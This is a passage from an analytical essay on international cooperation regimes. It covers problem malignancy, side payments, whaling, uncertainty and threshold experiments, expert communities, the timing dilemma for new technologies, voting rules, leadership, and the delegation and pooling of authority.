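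Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied that this concern weakens as the number of states grows. If two of ten equal states make a deal, one may gain a little less than its partner, but both move ahead of the other eight. By this reasoning, relative gains matter most between two states that far outweigh the rest, as the United States and China do in AI.

### Can a regime make a problem less malign?

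The substitute in the ten-state example made a malign problem benign without changing what anyone wanted. A problem's malignancy can therefore change, but a regime deserves credit for reducing it only if the regime helped cause the reduction.

The clearest success for side payments is the North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911. Fur seals breed on islands, most of them then Russian or American, while Canadian and Japanese ships hunted them at sea. As Mitchell and colleagues recount from Barrett's work, Russia and the United States paid Canada and Japan to stop their hunt completely, instead of negotiating limits on hunting by all four countries. This gave the countries with the most to lose a share in the recovery. But Young counts the fur seal regime among those that worked for a time and then declined or collapsed.

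Payments are harder to arrange when many states each benefit a little. In the ten-state example, a fifth state would lose 2.5 by acting, while the other nine would gain 9 in total. The nine could easily compensate it, but each would prefer that the others pay, so they face a smaller version of the original problem. The fur seal treaty had only two payers, and both had a lot to gain.

Trade measures work by making it less attractive to stay outside a treaty. Suppose each member restricts its trade with outsiders, lowering every outsider's payoff by 0.5. With four members, an outsider gets 4 − 2 = 2, still more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With six members, it gets 6 − 3 = 3 outside and 3.5 inside, so it joins, and the incentive grows with each new member until all ten are in. A treaty that takes effect only once enough states have ratified it can help states get past this threshold.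 The calculation assumes that restricting trade doesn't hurt the members. If it does, outsiders may reasonably doubt that members will carry out the restrictions.

Technology can remove the conflict, as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals largely did. A regime may speed up such an invention by promising a market for it. But Mitchell observes that states may ban a harmful activity when there are affordable alternatives and only restrain its growth when there are not. An ambitious ban may therefore be a result of the problem having already become easier, rather than the cause.

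Whaling shows how hard it is to tell these apart. After the Second World War, the Whaling Commission set a single Antarctic quota of 16,000 "blue whale units" (one unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales). It did not divide the quota between countries, so their fleets raced for it in what people called the "whaling Olympics". By 1965 the catch was down to 4,500 units. National quotas later reduced the competition, and in 1967 the commission agreed for the first time on a quota below the scientists' estimate of what the stock could sustain.

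Andresen thinks the whaling countries could hardly have achieved this without the commission, which is plausible. But the problem had also become easier because so many whales were gone. By the end of the 1960s only Japan and the Soviet Union still hunted in the Antarctic, so fewer governments had a large industry to protect. The dispute then shifted to whether anyone should hunt whales at all. Any state could join the whaling treaty, and a three-quarters majority could change the quotas. New members joined, and by 1982 enough countries opposed commercial whaling to stop it over the objections of most whaling states. *Exit Japan Exit International Whaling Commission* (2024) notes the paradox that the commission was exceedingly weak when whaling was a sizeable industry, while today hundreds of participants attend its meetings and the industry has vanished.

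### Does design matter more than malignancy?

Young claims that a regime's design often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. His examples are Atlantic tuna, where generally friendly states achieved poor results, and Antarctica, where the leading states created a successful regime at the height of the Cold War.

These examples are weaker than they look, because friendly states can face malign problems and hostile states can face benign ones. Canada and Spain may be allies, but a Canadian boat still loses the tuna that a Spanish boat catches first. In Antarctica, the superpowers were rivals everywhere else but had little to gain from a military base on the ice. The problem wasn't trivial, since several countries had competing claims to the territory, and the treaty was well designed in setting those claims aside. Still, restraint required little sacrifice. To support Young's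 claim, the comparison would need two equally malign problems governed by differently designed institutions.

The main reply to Young is that easier problems attract better designs. States readily accept inspections and penalties when they expect to comply anyway, and resist them when compliance would be a heavy burden. Comparing agreements on similar problems, as Mitchell proposes for tuna, helps separate the effect of the design from that of the problem. Researchers should presume that the problem dictated any feature that all these agreements share. Differences between the agreements show that negotiators had a choice. This approach seems right, though it can only reveal the effect of designs that some states have tried.

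For the most malign problems, states may reject the designs most likely to work. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013), in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?*, argue that an effective climate agreement would need strong enforcement, including incentives for countries to comply with deep commitments, but that governments will probably not accept such enforcement. Andresen, writing about the same negotiations, doubts that a bottom-up approach or smaller clubs of countries would have done better than the top-down approach, because "clever institutional design" can achieve only so much when political conflict is deep. Young may well be right about the choice between designs that states are willing to accept, but how malign a problem is strongly affects which designs they will accept.

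## How uncertainty helps and hinders cooperation

How malign a problem is depends on what states stand to gain and lose, but governments often have to guess at both. If their guesses differ, they may fail to cooperate. Uncertainty can also make agreement easier, because a state that can't tell whether it will lose has a reason to want fair rules. Whether uncertainty helps or hinders cooperation depends on which facts are missing.

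### Four kinds of uncertainty

- Governments may not know whether or how an activity does harm. When they began to negotiate over the ozone layer, scientists had predicted serious damage but not yet observed it.
- They may know that a danger exists but not where its threshold lies. Many fish stocks collapse once they fall below a certain size, which nobody knows in advance.
- They may not know what a remedy will cost, or whether it will work at all.
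- They may not know who will win or lose. A state that helps write the rules for a new technology can't always tell whether its own firms will be selling it or buying it in twenty years.

All four concern the problem and its remedies. They are different from doubts about whether other states will keep their word.

### Why uncertainty can block an agreement

Most scholars who explain cooperation by states' calculated interests think that uncertainty hinders it, according to *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025). One reason is that governments with little information form different expectations. Suppose a treaty would cost each of two states 4 and works only if both join. It would save each state 10 if the harm is real and nothing otherwise. A state that thinks the harm is 60% likely expects to save 6 and wants to join, while one that thinks it is 30% likely expects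 to save 3 and refuses, even though their interests are identical. Rabitz mentions a similar difficulty in monetary policy, where governments work with different models of the world economy.

Uncertainty also helps laggards, the states that resist stronger rules. Rabitz cites Helm's argument that states with different preferences can use uncertainty as a pretext for not cooperating. The reluctant state in the example might privately believe the 60% figure but claim 30%, hoping the other state will pay part of its costs. Pushers, the states that press for stronger rules, can't refute the claim while the science is unsettled. The laggard can also ask for more research, which sounds responsible and takes little effort.

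Some agreements succeed despite the doubts. *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz 2015) compares two environmental problems for which states created regimes, the ozone layer and long-lived toxic chemicals such as DDT, with two for which they did not, Arctic haze and deforestation. It finds that governments tolerate uncertainty about a regime's benefits more readily if they expect its costs to be low. This makes sense because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even against an unlikely harm. In the example, both states would join if the treaty cost 2. But low costs make any agreement easier, so it is hard to tell from four cases how much the kind of uncertainty mattered.

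### The veil of uncertainty

The argument that uncertainty can help cooperation comes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) applied it to international regimes. The philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Negotiators know which state they represent, but they may be behind a "veil of uncertainty", unable to predict how a rule will affect that state over time.

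Suppose two states are choosing between two rules for a new industry. The unequal rule gives 8 to whichever state wins the lead and nothing to the other, while the equal rule gives 5 to each. A state that is sure of winning prefers the unequal rule. A state that thinks its chances are even expects only 4 from the unequal rule, so it prefers the equal one. A state will prefer the unequal rule if it puts its chance of winning above 62.5%. If both put their chances at 70%, as overconfident rivals might, both will choose the unequal rule, although the equal one would give them more in total.

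Governments are probably less certain how a rule will affect them when it is general and lasts a long time, because a government can foresee its position next year much better than its position in thirty years.

Uncertainty about the harm, the threshold or the cost of remedies tends to block agreements, because states then disagree about whether there is anything to gain. Uncertainty about who will win or lose can help states agree (the "veil of uncertainty"), but only if they are fairly sure that they need rules at all. The same gap in knowledge can create both kinds of uncertainty. For example, if states don't know how climate change will affect rainfall, they can't tell which of them will suffer most, but they also find it harder to tell what they would gain from cutting emissions.

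States often have little uncertainty about how rules for a new technology would affect them. Rabitz points out that a few states usually hold most of the expertise and patents at first, and know they are ahead. For instance, states with advanced space programmes want rules that let them keep the commercial benefits of space, while states without one want a share.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

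Scott Barrett, who modelled self-enforcing treaties, later studied with Astrid Dannenberg how people cooperate when they don't know where a dangerous threshold lies. For their first experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), they recruited 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate.

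In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Putting in 15 chips costs a student €6 and returns €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. If the other nine have put in 135 chips, this contribution saves the student €15. Nobody gains by free riding, so the group only has to coordinate. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in these circumstances "nature herself enforces an agreement".

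In another version, a spinning wheel picked the threshold after the students had contributed, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. Each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, a student who buys an expensive chip gets back €0.20 for €1. The group as a whole gets €2, so it does best if everyone buys all 20 chips, but no student gains by buying the expensive ones. Because the first hundred chips don't lower the risk, even a cheap chip returns only €0.05 for €0.10 if nobody buys expensive ones. The students now face the same problem as the two polluters, although they have as much to lose as before.

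A threshold that is only slightly uncertain should still allow cooperation. If it can lie anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers a student's expected loss by 15/*R*. Provided that the others do their part, buying an expensive chip pays if

15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that *R* can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by running three narrower ranges with 300 new students and comparing them with two of the earlier versions.

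| Threshold (chips) | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version gave enough for a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. In the version with the widest range, only one group lowered its risk of the loss at all, to 93%. Students in that version proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 among those who knew the threshold, but then contributed about half as much.

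Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by about half but saved no groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 changed the outcome. Better science may therefore do little for cooperation until it leaves very little uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may be false, or may come too late for governments to do much about it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. When the threshold was fixed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. But even a €10 loss is nearly twice the €5.25 it costs a student to help avoid it, so the students knew the loss was worth avoiding whatever its size. Governments that doubt whether there is any harm at all can't be sure of that.

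People seem to cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, but less than when they know the threshold, according to the experiments reviewed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

### From students to states

Unlike governments, students can be assigned at random to groups that differ only in what they know about the threshold. The results therefore show that uncertainty about a threshold can by itself stop a group from cooperating.

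These experiments show much less about how large the effect would be among states. Each version had only ten groups. The students were all in the same position, played for real only once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, while states differ greatly, deal with each other for decades and can restrict trade with those who refuse to help. The students also knew the exact odds, which governments rarely do. Some of these differences should make cooperation easier for states and others harder.

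Barrett and Dannenberg think threshold uncertainty explains why governments agreed at Copenhagen in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it. The students in the experiment behaved in much the same way, but there are other explanations for what the governments did. Some may expect deep cuts to cost them more than the damage would, in which case even a known threshold would not persuade them to make the cuts. The experiment excluded this possibility by making the loss cheap to avoid.

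### When governments listen to experts

Governments that can't judge a problem themselves turn to people who claim to understand it. Haas (1992) calls such people an "epistemic community" if they form a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a policy-relevant field. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem. They needn't be natural scientists.

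Haas argues that experts gain influence when governments face uncertainty. Officials who don't understand a problem can't tell what their country's interests are, so they ask experts for advice. The experts explain the causes, which may lead several governments to see their interests in the same way, and they often propose policies too. Some then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the original demand for advice.

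Nuclear arms control is a good example of cooperation under uncertainty because there was no nuclear war to learn from. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders got their expectations of such a war from theories and models developed by a community of American experts. In his view, these experts played a key role in creating the international understanding behind arms control.

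Research on scientific assessments usually names three conditions for influence. An assessment must be salient (it answers a question governments face at the time), credible (governments believe its findings) and legitimate (governments consider the process fair). These conditions can conflict. Other specialists may trust a panel of the best specialists from three rich countries, but governments with nobody on it may suspect that it represents their rivals' interests. Adding members nominated by governments can make the panel more legitimate but less credible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI both face this trade-off.

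Critics object that governments can choose experts who already agree with them. If a government that wants a ban appoints scientists who favour one, their advice explains little about its policy. Haas and his colleagues tried to address this by comparing policymakers before and after experts became active, and countries with and without an active expert community. These comparisons help, but experts may become active in the countries where officials are already receptive. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, also complains that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases, which makes it even harder to separate the experts' influence from that of politics.

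Haas accepts that power limits what experts can achieve. One study in the special issue found that economists' agreement on how to run the postwar economy mattered only in areas away from the main political fights. Young thinks influence runs both ways, since interested parties try to control ideas but don't always succeed. This is probably right, and it suggests that experts matter most before interests are fixed, when they can help a government work out what it wants. Once a government is sure, they will rarely change its mind.

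### The timing dilemma

The best time for experts to shape policy on a new technology is also when they know least about it. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Governments could still control a young technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

Rabitz extends the argument to cooperation between states. When a technology is new, he argues, states disagree about its risks and benefits, and the few that lead in it want different rules from the rest. Both obstacles shrink as knowledge improves and the technology spreads. Meanwhile, industries, laws and daily habits form around the technology and make it harder to change, which researchers call lock-in. Early rules therefore tend to be weak, and later ones tend to make existing practice binding without improving it much.

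Suppose that over twenty years the share of the necessary rules that states can agree on rises steadily from 10% to 90%, while the share of the technology that rules can still change falls steadily from 90% to 10%. Rules made at the start or the end would achieve 9% of what is needed (0.1 × 0.9). Rules made halfway through would achieve the most, but still only 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

Rabitz's example of acting early is synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things. States have produced little beyond non-binding guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes. Research is concentrated in China and a few industrialized countries. The United States has opposed rules that would weaken its companies' patents or burden the companies with risk assessments. Countries with little capacity of their own have asked for access to the technology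 or protection from its risks.

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to act late. Only four countries used the first pressurized water reactors in the 1950s, but 32 had reactors by 2024. Governments had also learned that waste was hard to store and that no design could eliminate accidents. The rules became firmer, as Rabitz expects. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted two agreements, on reporting accidents and on helping each other afterwards, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 made existing technical standards binding. But the first two agreements did nothing to prevent accidents, and the 1994 convention has only weak rules on reporting and review. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a study of the history of the bomb, describes a similar sequence for nuclear weapons. People disagreed at first about whether these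 weapons endangered all humanity, and states still have them.

The theory fits both cases, though lock-in isn't the only plausible reason for weak nuclear safety rules. Governments dislike foreign inspectors in their power stations, and they might have resisted strong oversight just as much in 1955. The effect of concentration is also less clear than Rabitz suggests. When a few states lead, they have more to lose from strict rules, but fewer governments need to agree. The small number of factories also made the ozone rules easier to enforce. Uncertainty also doesn't always fall with time. If a technology keeps acquiring new abilities, governments may still be uncertain about its risks when it is already hard to change.

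### Treaties designed to change

States can respond to the dilemma by agreeing early on rules that are meant to change. The loosest form is a framework agreement, which sets general aims and a procedure for adding obligations later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but it gave governments a forum to negotiate them, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But a framework can substitute for action if later agreements are weak or never come. Rabitz counts early soft rules among the causes of lock-in, because states tend to build on them instead of starting afresh.

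A review clause commits the parties to reconsider a rule on fixed dates. If they can't agree on a new rule, the old one stays in place, so a party that resists change can keep it by withholding agreement. With an expiry date, the rule lapses unless the parties renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, originally ran for 25 years from 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Expiry dates make it easier to accept a rule that may turn out to be too strict, but they are dangerous for rules that guard against a catastrophe, since one failed negotiation can end the protection. It seems better for the limits in such rules to tighten automatically unless the parties vote to relax them.

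Escape clauses allow a state to suspend an obligation in certain circumstances without leaving the treaty. Under international trade rules, for example, a country may temporarily restrict imports if a sudden surge seriously injures one of its industries. Such clauses are useful when states don't know what compliance will cost them. Suppose a treaty is worth 3 a year to a state, and complying costs it 2 in most years but 20 in one year out of ten. Its average cost is 3.8, so it won't join. If it may suspend its obligations for a fee of 5, it will pay the fee only in the expensive years, and its average cost falls to 2.3, so it will join. But if the fee is below 2, the state will never comply, because paying the fee is cheaper even in a normal year.

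A treaty may be flexible because a powerful, reluctant state insisted on loopholes, rather than because states were responding to uncertainty. In *Rational design in motion*, a study of the climate regime, Thompson (2010) criticizes scholars for inferring from finished agreements why states chose a design, and argues that they also need to examine the bargaining that led to it.

Flexibility also has a drawback, because it removes some of the uncertainty that helps governments agree. A government can predict fairly well how a five-year rule will affect it, so it will bargain harder for its own advantage than it would over a permanent rule. Negotiators can reduce this problem by making the procedures and cost-sharing principles permanent, while leaving the numerical limits open to revision.

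## Problem-solving capacity: institutions, power and leadership

Regimes that face equally difficult problems can differ in their means of solving them. Some decide by vote and have a large staff, while others need every government's consent and rely on a few officials. Researchers in the Oslo-Seattle project, which produced the 2002 book by Miles and colleagues, call these means problem-solving capacity. Breitmeier and colleagues describe its three components as the institutional setting, the distribution of power, and the supply of informal leadership. In the project's model, more capacity can make a regime effective either directly or by leading states to collaborate more closely.

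### Decision rules, secretariats and expert bodies

The project's index measures institutional capacity by combining the decision rule, any fast-track options, the role of the secretariat, and the role of conference presidents and committee chairs.

A decision rule sets how many states must agree before a measure passes. Suppose ten states are negotiating a cut in pollution. The least willing state would accept a cut of at most 5%, the second least willing at most 10%, and so on up to 50%.

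| Votes needed | Strictest cut that can pass | States outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5% | 0 |
| Eight (three-quarters) | 15% | 2 |
| Six (simple majority) | 25% | 4 |

Under unanimity, the least willing state sets the limit for everyone. Majority voting removes that state's veto, but few regimes use it. It applied in only 12% of the Oslo-Seattle cases and 18% of cases in the International Regimes Database, which covers 23 environmental regimes. Fast-track options can make unanimity less of an obstacle by letting willing states go ahead without the rest.

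Secretariats and chairs help states find agreements that all would accept but might otherwise miss. Delegations tend to hide how much they would concede, and they suspect that a rival's draft contains a trap. A secretariat that has spoken privately with all of them can write a draft that no single government has to defend. The chair then chooses the text the meeting works from and the small group that tries to settle the remaining disputes.

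Expert bodies can help states agree by reducing uncertainty about a risk. In the earlier example, two states with identical interests failed to agree on a treaty because one thought the harm 60% likely and the other 30%. If both trusted a joint panel that put the likelihood at 50%, each would expect the treaty to save it 5, more than the cost of 4, and both would join. Young thinks people often overlook this role because they see regimes mainly as sets of regulations.

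### Power over the activity and power in the negotiation

Many states are neither pushers nor laggards, and a state can press for stronger rules on one problem and resist them on another. The United States pushed to end commercial whaling but has resisted strict rules on synthetic biology.

The Oslo-Seattle researchers distinguish power in the "basic game", the activity the regime is supposed to govern, from power in the "negotiation game". A state has power in the basic game if it causes much of the harm and could stop, or if it controls something the states causing the harm need. Power in the negotiation game comes from votes, allies and influence over the agenda.

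The difference matters because many treaties let an outvoted state file an objection and remain unbound. Suppose the six more willing states in the example vote for a 25% cut, and the other four object and cut nothing. If all ten pollute equally, total pollution falls by 15%, three times as much as under unanimity. But if the six produce only a tenth of the pollution, the total falls by 2.5%, half as much as under unanimity. Majority voting does better here only if the six produce more than a fifth of the pollution.

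Whaling is a real example of this split. By 1982 opponents of whaling had enough votes to pass a ban on commercial whaling, but the whaling countries still controlled the ships. Because Norway had objected to the ban, it did not break the treaty when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Power over an activity can also shift after the negotiations end. *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) credits the Kyoto Protocol primarily to the European Union and the United States, and notes that its narrow focus on emissions commitments became more obsolete as developing countries produced more of the world's emissions. The protocol's obligations bound only industrialized states, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so the states it bound controlled less and less of the problem. *Regime Effectiveness* still attributes the poor results mainly to the malignancy of the problem, with the protocol's design as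 an additional reason.

Pushers may often have more power in negotiations than over the activity being regulated. The Oslo-Seattle coders gave them the advantage in 42% of cases, compared with 70% in the International Regimes Database. Part of the gap comes from the choice of regimes, but even when the two projects disagreed about the same regime, the database put pushers in the better position about 70% of the time. Breitmeier and colleagues say the difference would have been smaller if the Oslo-Seattle analysis had focused on power in the negotiation instead of mainly on power over the activity.

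### When a new voting rule helps

A new voting rule helps pushers only if they can form a winning coalition, a group with enough votes to pass a measure. Suppose ten states switch from unanimity to a three-quarters majority, which requires eight votes. The switch changes the result only when eight or nine states support a measure. With fewer than eight supporters it fails under both rules, and with all ten it passes under both.

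Underdal later found this pattern in the Oslo-Seattle data. Moving from consensus to a qualified majority seemed to improve effectiveness mainly, and perhaps only, where the pushers held more power. Breitmeier and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in the other database. They add that a strict decision rule and powerful laggards can each keep a regime ineffective, so removing one obstacle may achieve little while the other remains. Voting rules may therefore matter even where changing them alone has had no effect.

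Pushers can try to enlarge their coalition by offering payments, trading concessions or recruiting new members, but they can recruit only states that the treaty allows to join. Mitchell and colleagues contrast the whaling treaty, which was open to every state, with the fur seal treaty of 1911 and the polar bear treaty of 1973, which admitted only states that hunted the animals. Closed membership excludes pushers with no stake in the hunt, but it also means that every voting member controls part of the hunting.

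Once an international body passes a measure, its members have to carry it out. In a national parliament, a bare majority can be enough, since the state enforces the law on the losing side too. Young argues that international regimes usually need the largest coalition possible. Pushers should therefore make participation attractive to others, even when they already have the votes.

### How closely states collaborate

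The Oslo-Seattle model includes a level of collaboration, which Breitmeier and colleagues describe as the types of functions under collective or centralized control. Collaboration ranges from joint discussion to fully integrated planning and implementation, and one can order the steps between them by how much governments leave to each other:

- Joint discussion without joint action: governments negotiated on forests for years without agreeing on a binding convention.
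- Tacit coordination: the superpowers respected each other's spheres of influence without a formal agreement.
- Explicit rules that each state carries out on its own: the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons, but no international body routinely checks compliance.
- Explicit rules with a joint review of results: under the European air pollution agreements, a common programme tracks how much pollution crosses borders.
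- Joint planning with national implementation: Norway and Russia agree on yearly catch limits for cod in the Barents Sea, and each enforces them itself.
- Joint planning and implementation: through Intelsat, founded in 1964, member countries owned and ran a network of communications satellites together.

*Conceptualizing interstate cooperation* uses a coarser division into tacit coordination, explicit coordination and joint action.

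Closer collaboration leaves fewer opportunities to cheat. States that run a satellite system together, as they did through Intelsat, don't need to check whether each has launched its share. But closer collaboration isn't always better, since coordinating radio frequencies takes little more than an agreed table of allocations. States also collaborate closely more easily when their interests already agree, as they largely did on satellites, so Intelsat's success doesn't show that the same arrangement would work for a malign problem.

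### Leading by resources, ideas, skill and example

Young (1991) distinguished structural, intellectual and entrepreneurial leaders. Structural leaders use resources such as money or access to a large market to reward states that cooperate and pressure those that don't. Structural leadership can change a laggard's interests, so it is probably the most useful kind for malign problems.

Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how governments understand a problem. The American experts whose theories shaped nuclear arms control led in this way.

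Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to choose which issues to negotiate together, propose compromises and persuade governments that a deal is within reach. The standard example is Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme during the ozone negotiations. Mitchell and colleagues find his role compelling because the negotiations succeeded before scientists had resolved the uncertainty. That is some evidence of his influence, but governments may also have been willing to act early because the chemicals had only a few producers. A skilled broker can help states reach a deal only if there is one that would benefit all of them.

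A state can also lead by example, but only under certain conditions. In the earlier model of ten states, one state's action gives the others no new reason to act, so the example has to affect them in some other way. It might lower the cost for later states, as Germany's solar subsidies did by helping to create a mass market for panels. Where success depends on the state that does the least, it might convince hesitant states that their own effort won't be wasted.

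### Money, staff and expertise

Institutions and leaders need material resources, and a staff shortage can make cooperation harder even when the rules stay the same. Suppose a secretariat has to review a yearly report from each of 190 states, and one expert can review 22 reports a year. It needs nine experts to keep up. With only three, it reviews each state about once every three years. If other states learn of cheating only from these reviews, a cheat may escape notice for up to three years. In the repeated game between two polluters, cooperation would then require states to value next year's payoff at about 0.79 of this year's, up from 0.5.

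The source of the resources also matters. If a few donors provide most of a secretariat's budget, it may hesitate to criticize them. It may also have to borrow experts from the companies or ministries it reviews if most specialists in the field work for them.

States need resources of their own to comply. Mitchell and colleagues note that developing countries often have good reason to protect endangered species, because wildlife attracts tourists, but lack the money and administration to do it. Punishing such a country for failing to comply would do little good, while paying for rangers might help.

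### The circularity objection

Researchers may judge capacity from success and then use it to explain success. This is especially likely when they assess leadership, because the same actions by a chair may look skilful if a treaty is signed and clumsy if the talks fail. Andresen and Hey (2005) recommend studying effectiveness to learn about regimes' strengths and weaknesses, and so about their problem-solving capacity. That is a sensible way to look for lessons, but a capacity rating based on results can't also be used to explain them.

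A small bias in rating capacity can create a false link between capacity and success. Suppose that capacity has no effect, and that ten of 20 strong regimes and ten of 20 weak ones succeed. Coders who know the results misjudge six regimes, rating three of the weak successes as strong and three of the strong failures as weak. The success rate is now 65% for regimes rated strong and 35% for those rated weak.

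This criticism applies to the Oslo-Seattle team's coding of capacity as well as malignancy, because the team coded both from its own case studies of effectiveness. For the International Regimes Database, researchers divided the regimes into 92 parts, and two experts independently coded 80 of them. This helps to catch individual errors, but not a bias that both experts share because they know how the regimes turned out.

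Facts recorded before the results were known, such as the voting rule, the budget and the number of staff, would be better evidence. Leadership is harder to measure this way, but coders could rate chairs from meeting records that omit the outcome. Researchers could also rate new regimes now and wait to see which succeed.

One result suggests that coders did not simply match their capacity scores to the outcomes. Breitmeier and colleagues used a model that combines the type of problem, capacity and one other regime feature to predict changes in effectiveness within regimes. It predicted increases fairly well, but none of the declines it predicted happened, and it missed every decline that did happen. If coders had lowered capacity scores whenever a regime declined, the model should have predicted declines better. This doesn't rule out a milder bias, particularly towards successful regimes.

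### Does capacity only reflect how much states care?

Governments choose a regime's voting rules and pay for its staff. Those that care strongly about a problem may both build a strong regime and change their behaviour, even if the regime itself has no effect. The distribution of power is also hard to distinguish from concern, because a state counts as a pusher when it wants stronger rules. Even if coders measured capacity perfectly, its effect would still be hard to separate from that of concern.

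Mitchell and colleagues recommend estimating what would have happened without the regime and combining that with evidence of how the regime changed what states did. To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers also need to ask what the same regime would have achieved with fewer staff, a stricter voting rule or a less able chair.

The most convincing evidence would come from changes in a regime's capacity that are unrelated to how much states care about the problem. For example, the chair may rotate to another country on a fixed schedule, or a currency may fall and shrink a budget that no government voted to cut. If the regime then does better or worse while states care as much as before, capacity probably has an effect of its own.

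The whaling treaty comes close to such a test. Its three-quarters rule dates from 1946, decades before most members opposed commercial whaling, so that opposition can't explain the rule. Under a unanimity rule, the whaling states could have blocked the 1982 ban, so the voting rule affected the regime's output. Its effect on the number of whales killed is less certain, because much of the industry had already disappeared.

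Capacity can matter even when it results from concern about the problem. A town may buy a fire engine because it fears fires, but the engine still puts them out. The objection is stronger against the idea that outsiders can make a regime effective by giving it money and staff. If the member states don't care about the problem, they may ignore even a well-equipped secretariat.

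## Authority: what states delegate and how rules are enforced

A well-equipped international body also needs authority, meaning permission to act. A satellite company may be able to photograph every missile silo in a country, but it has no authority to send anyone inside. An inspectorate may have that authority but lack the capacity to use it because it has too few inspectors.

Authority is the right, granted by states, to decide, inspect, judge or sanction in ways that bind or influence them. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, study legal authority, which rests on formal rules, covers only specified matters and belongs to an office rather than a person. They point out that a body can have authority even if it is sometimes disobeyed, just as speed limits remain law even though drivers sometimes break them.

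Legitimacy is states' acceptance that a body ought to have its powers and uses them fairly. A government can admit that a ruling binds it and still think the court is biased. Young thinks legitimacy matters most where members have to keep contributing for years, because it is hard to force them to.

Researchers don't always separate authority from institutional capacity. The Oslo-Seattle index of institutional capacity includes the voting rule and the role of the secretariat, which are also grants of authority. If the index predicts success, that may be partly because of authority.

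### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three properties to describe how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it says what they must do. Delegation is how far states let third parties interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. An arrangement can be strong on one property and weak on another.

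| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European rules on business competition | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Forest principles of 1992 | Low | High | Low |
| G7 | Low | Low | Low |

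Even a binding treaty may oblige states to do little. The International Monetary Fund's founding agreement asks members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state itself judges whether they do.

The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. Usually there is no court, so states interpret the rule themselves and can choose the reading that suits them. Where there is a court, a vague rule gives its judges more power. The European competition rules banned agreements that distort competition but did not list them all, and European judges and officials developed the ban into a detailed body of law. At the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted to limit the court's discretion, so it asked for precise definitions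 of every crime. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate low delegation. Adding the three properties into a single score would hide this relationship.

These three features do not measure how strict a rule is or whether states obey it. A treaty can be binding, precise and subject to a court while permitting everything its members already do.

### Delegating and pooling

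Hooghe and Marks divide authority in another way, into delegation and pooling. States delegate authority when they grant powers to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court, and they risk that the body will pursue its own agenda. They pool authority when they decide together under rules that allow a majority to outvote a minority, so each state risks being outvoted.

To measure delegation, Hooghe and Marks checked whether, in 2010, the secretariats of 72 organizations could take the initiative in nine ways, such as by drafting the budget, proposing policies or suspending a member. They left out courts, which they think need separate treatment. To measure pooling, they examined how final decisions are made in six areas, including policy, the budget and the admission of members. An organization gets full marks in an area if a majority can take binding decisions that need no ratification,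 and none if decisions must be unanimous. Supermajorities, non-binding decisions and ratification requirements give scores in between. The totals for delegation and pooling each run from 0 to 1. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) later scored 76 organizations for every year from 1950 to 2010.

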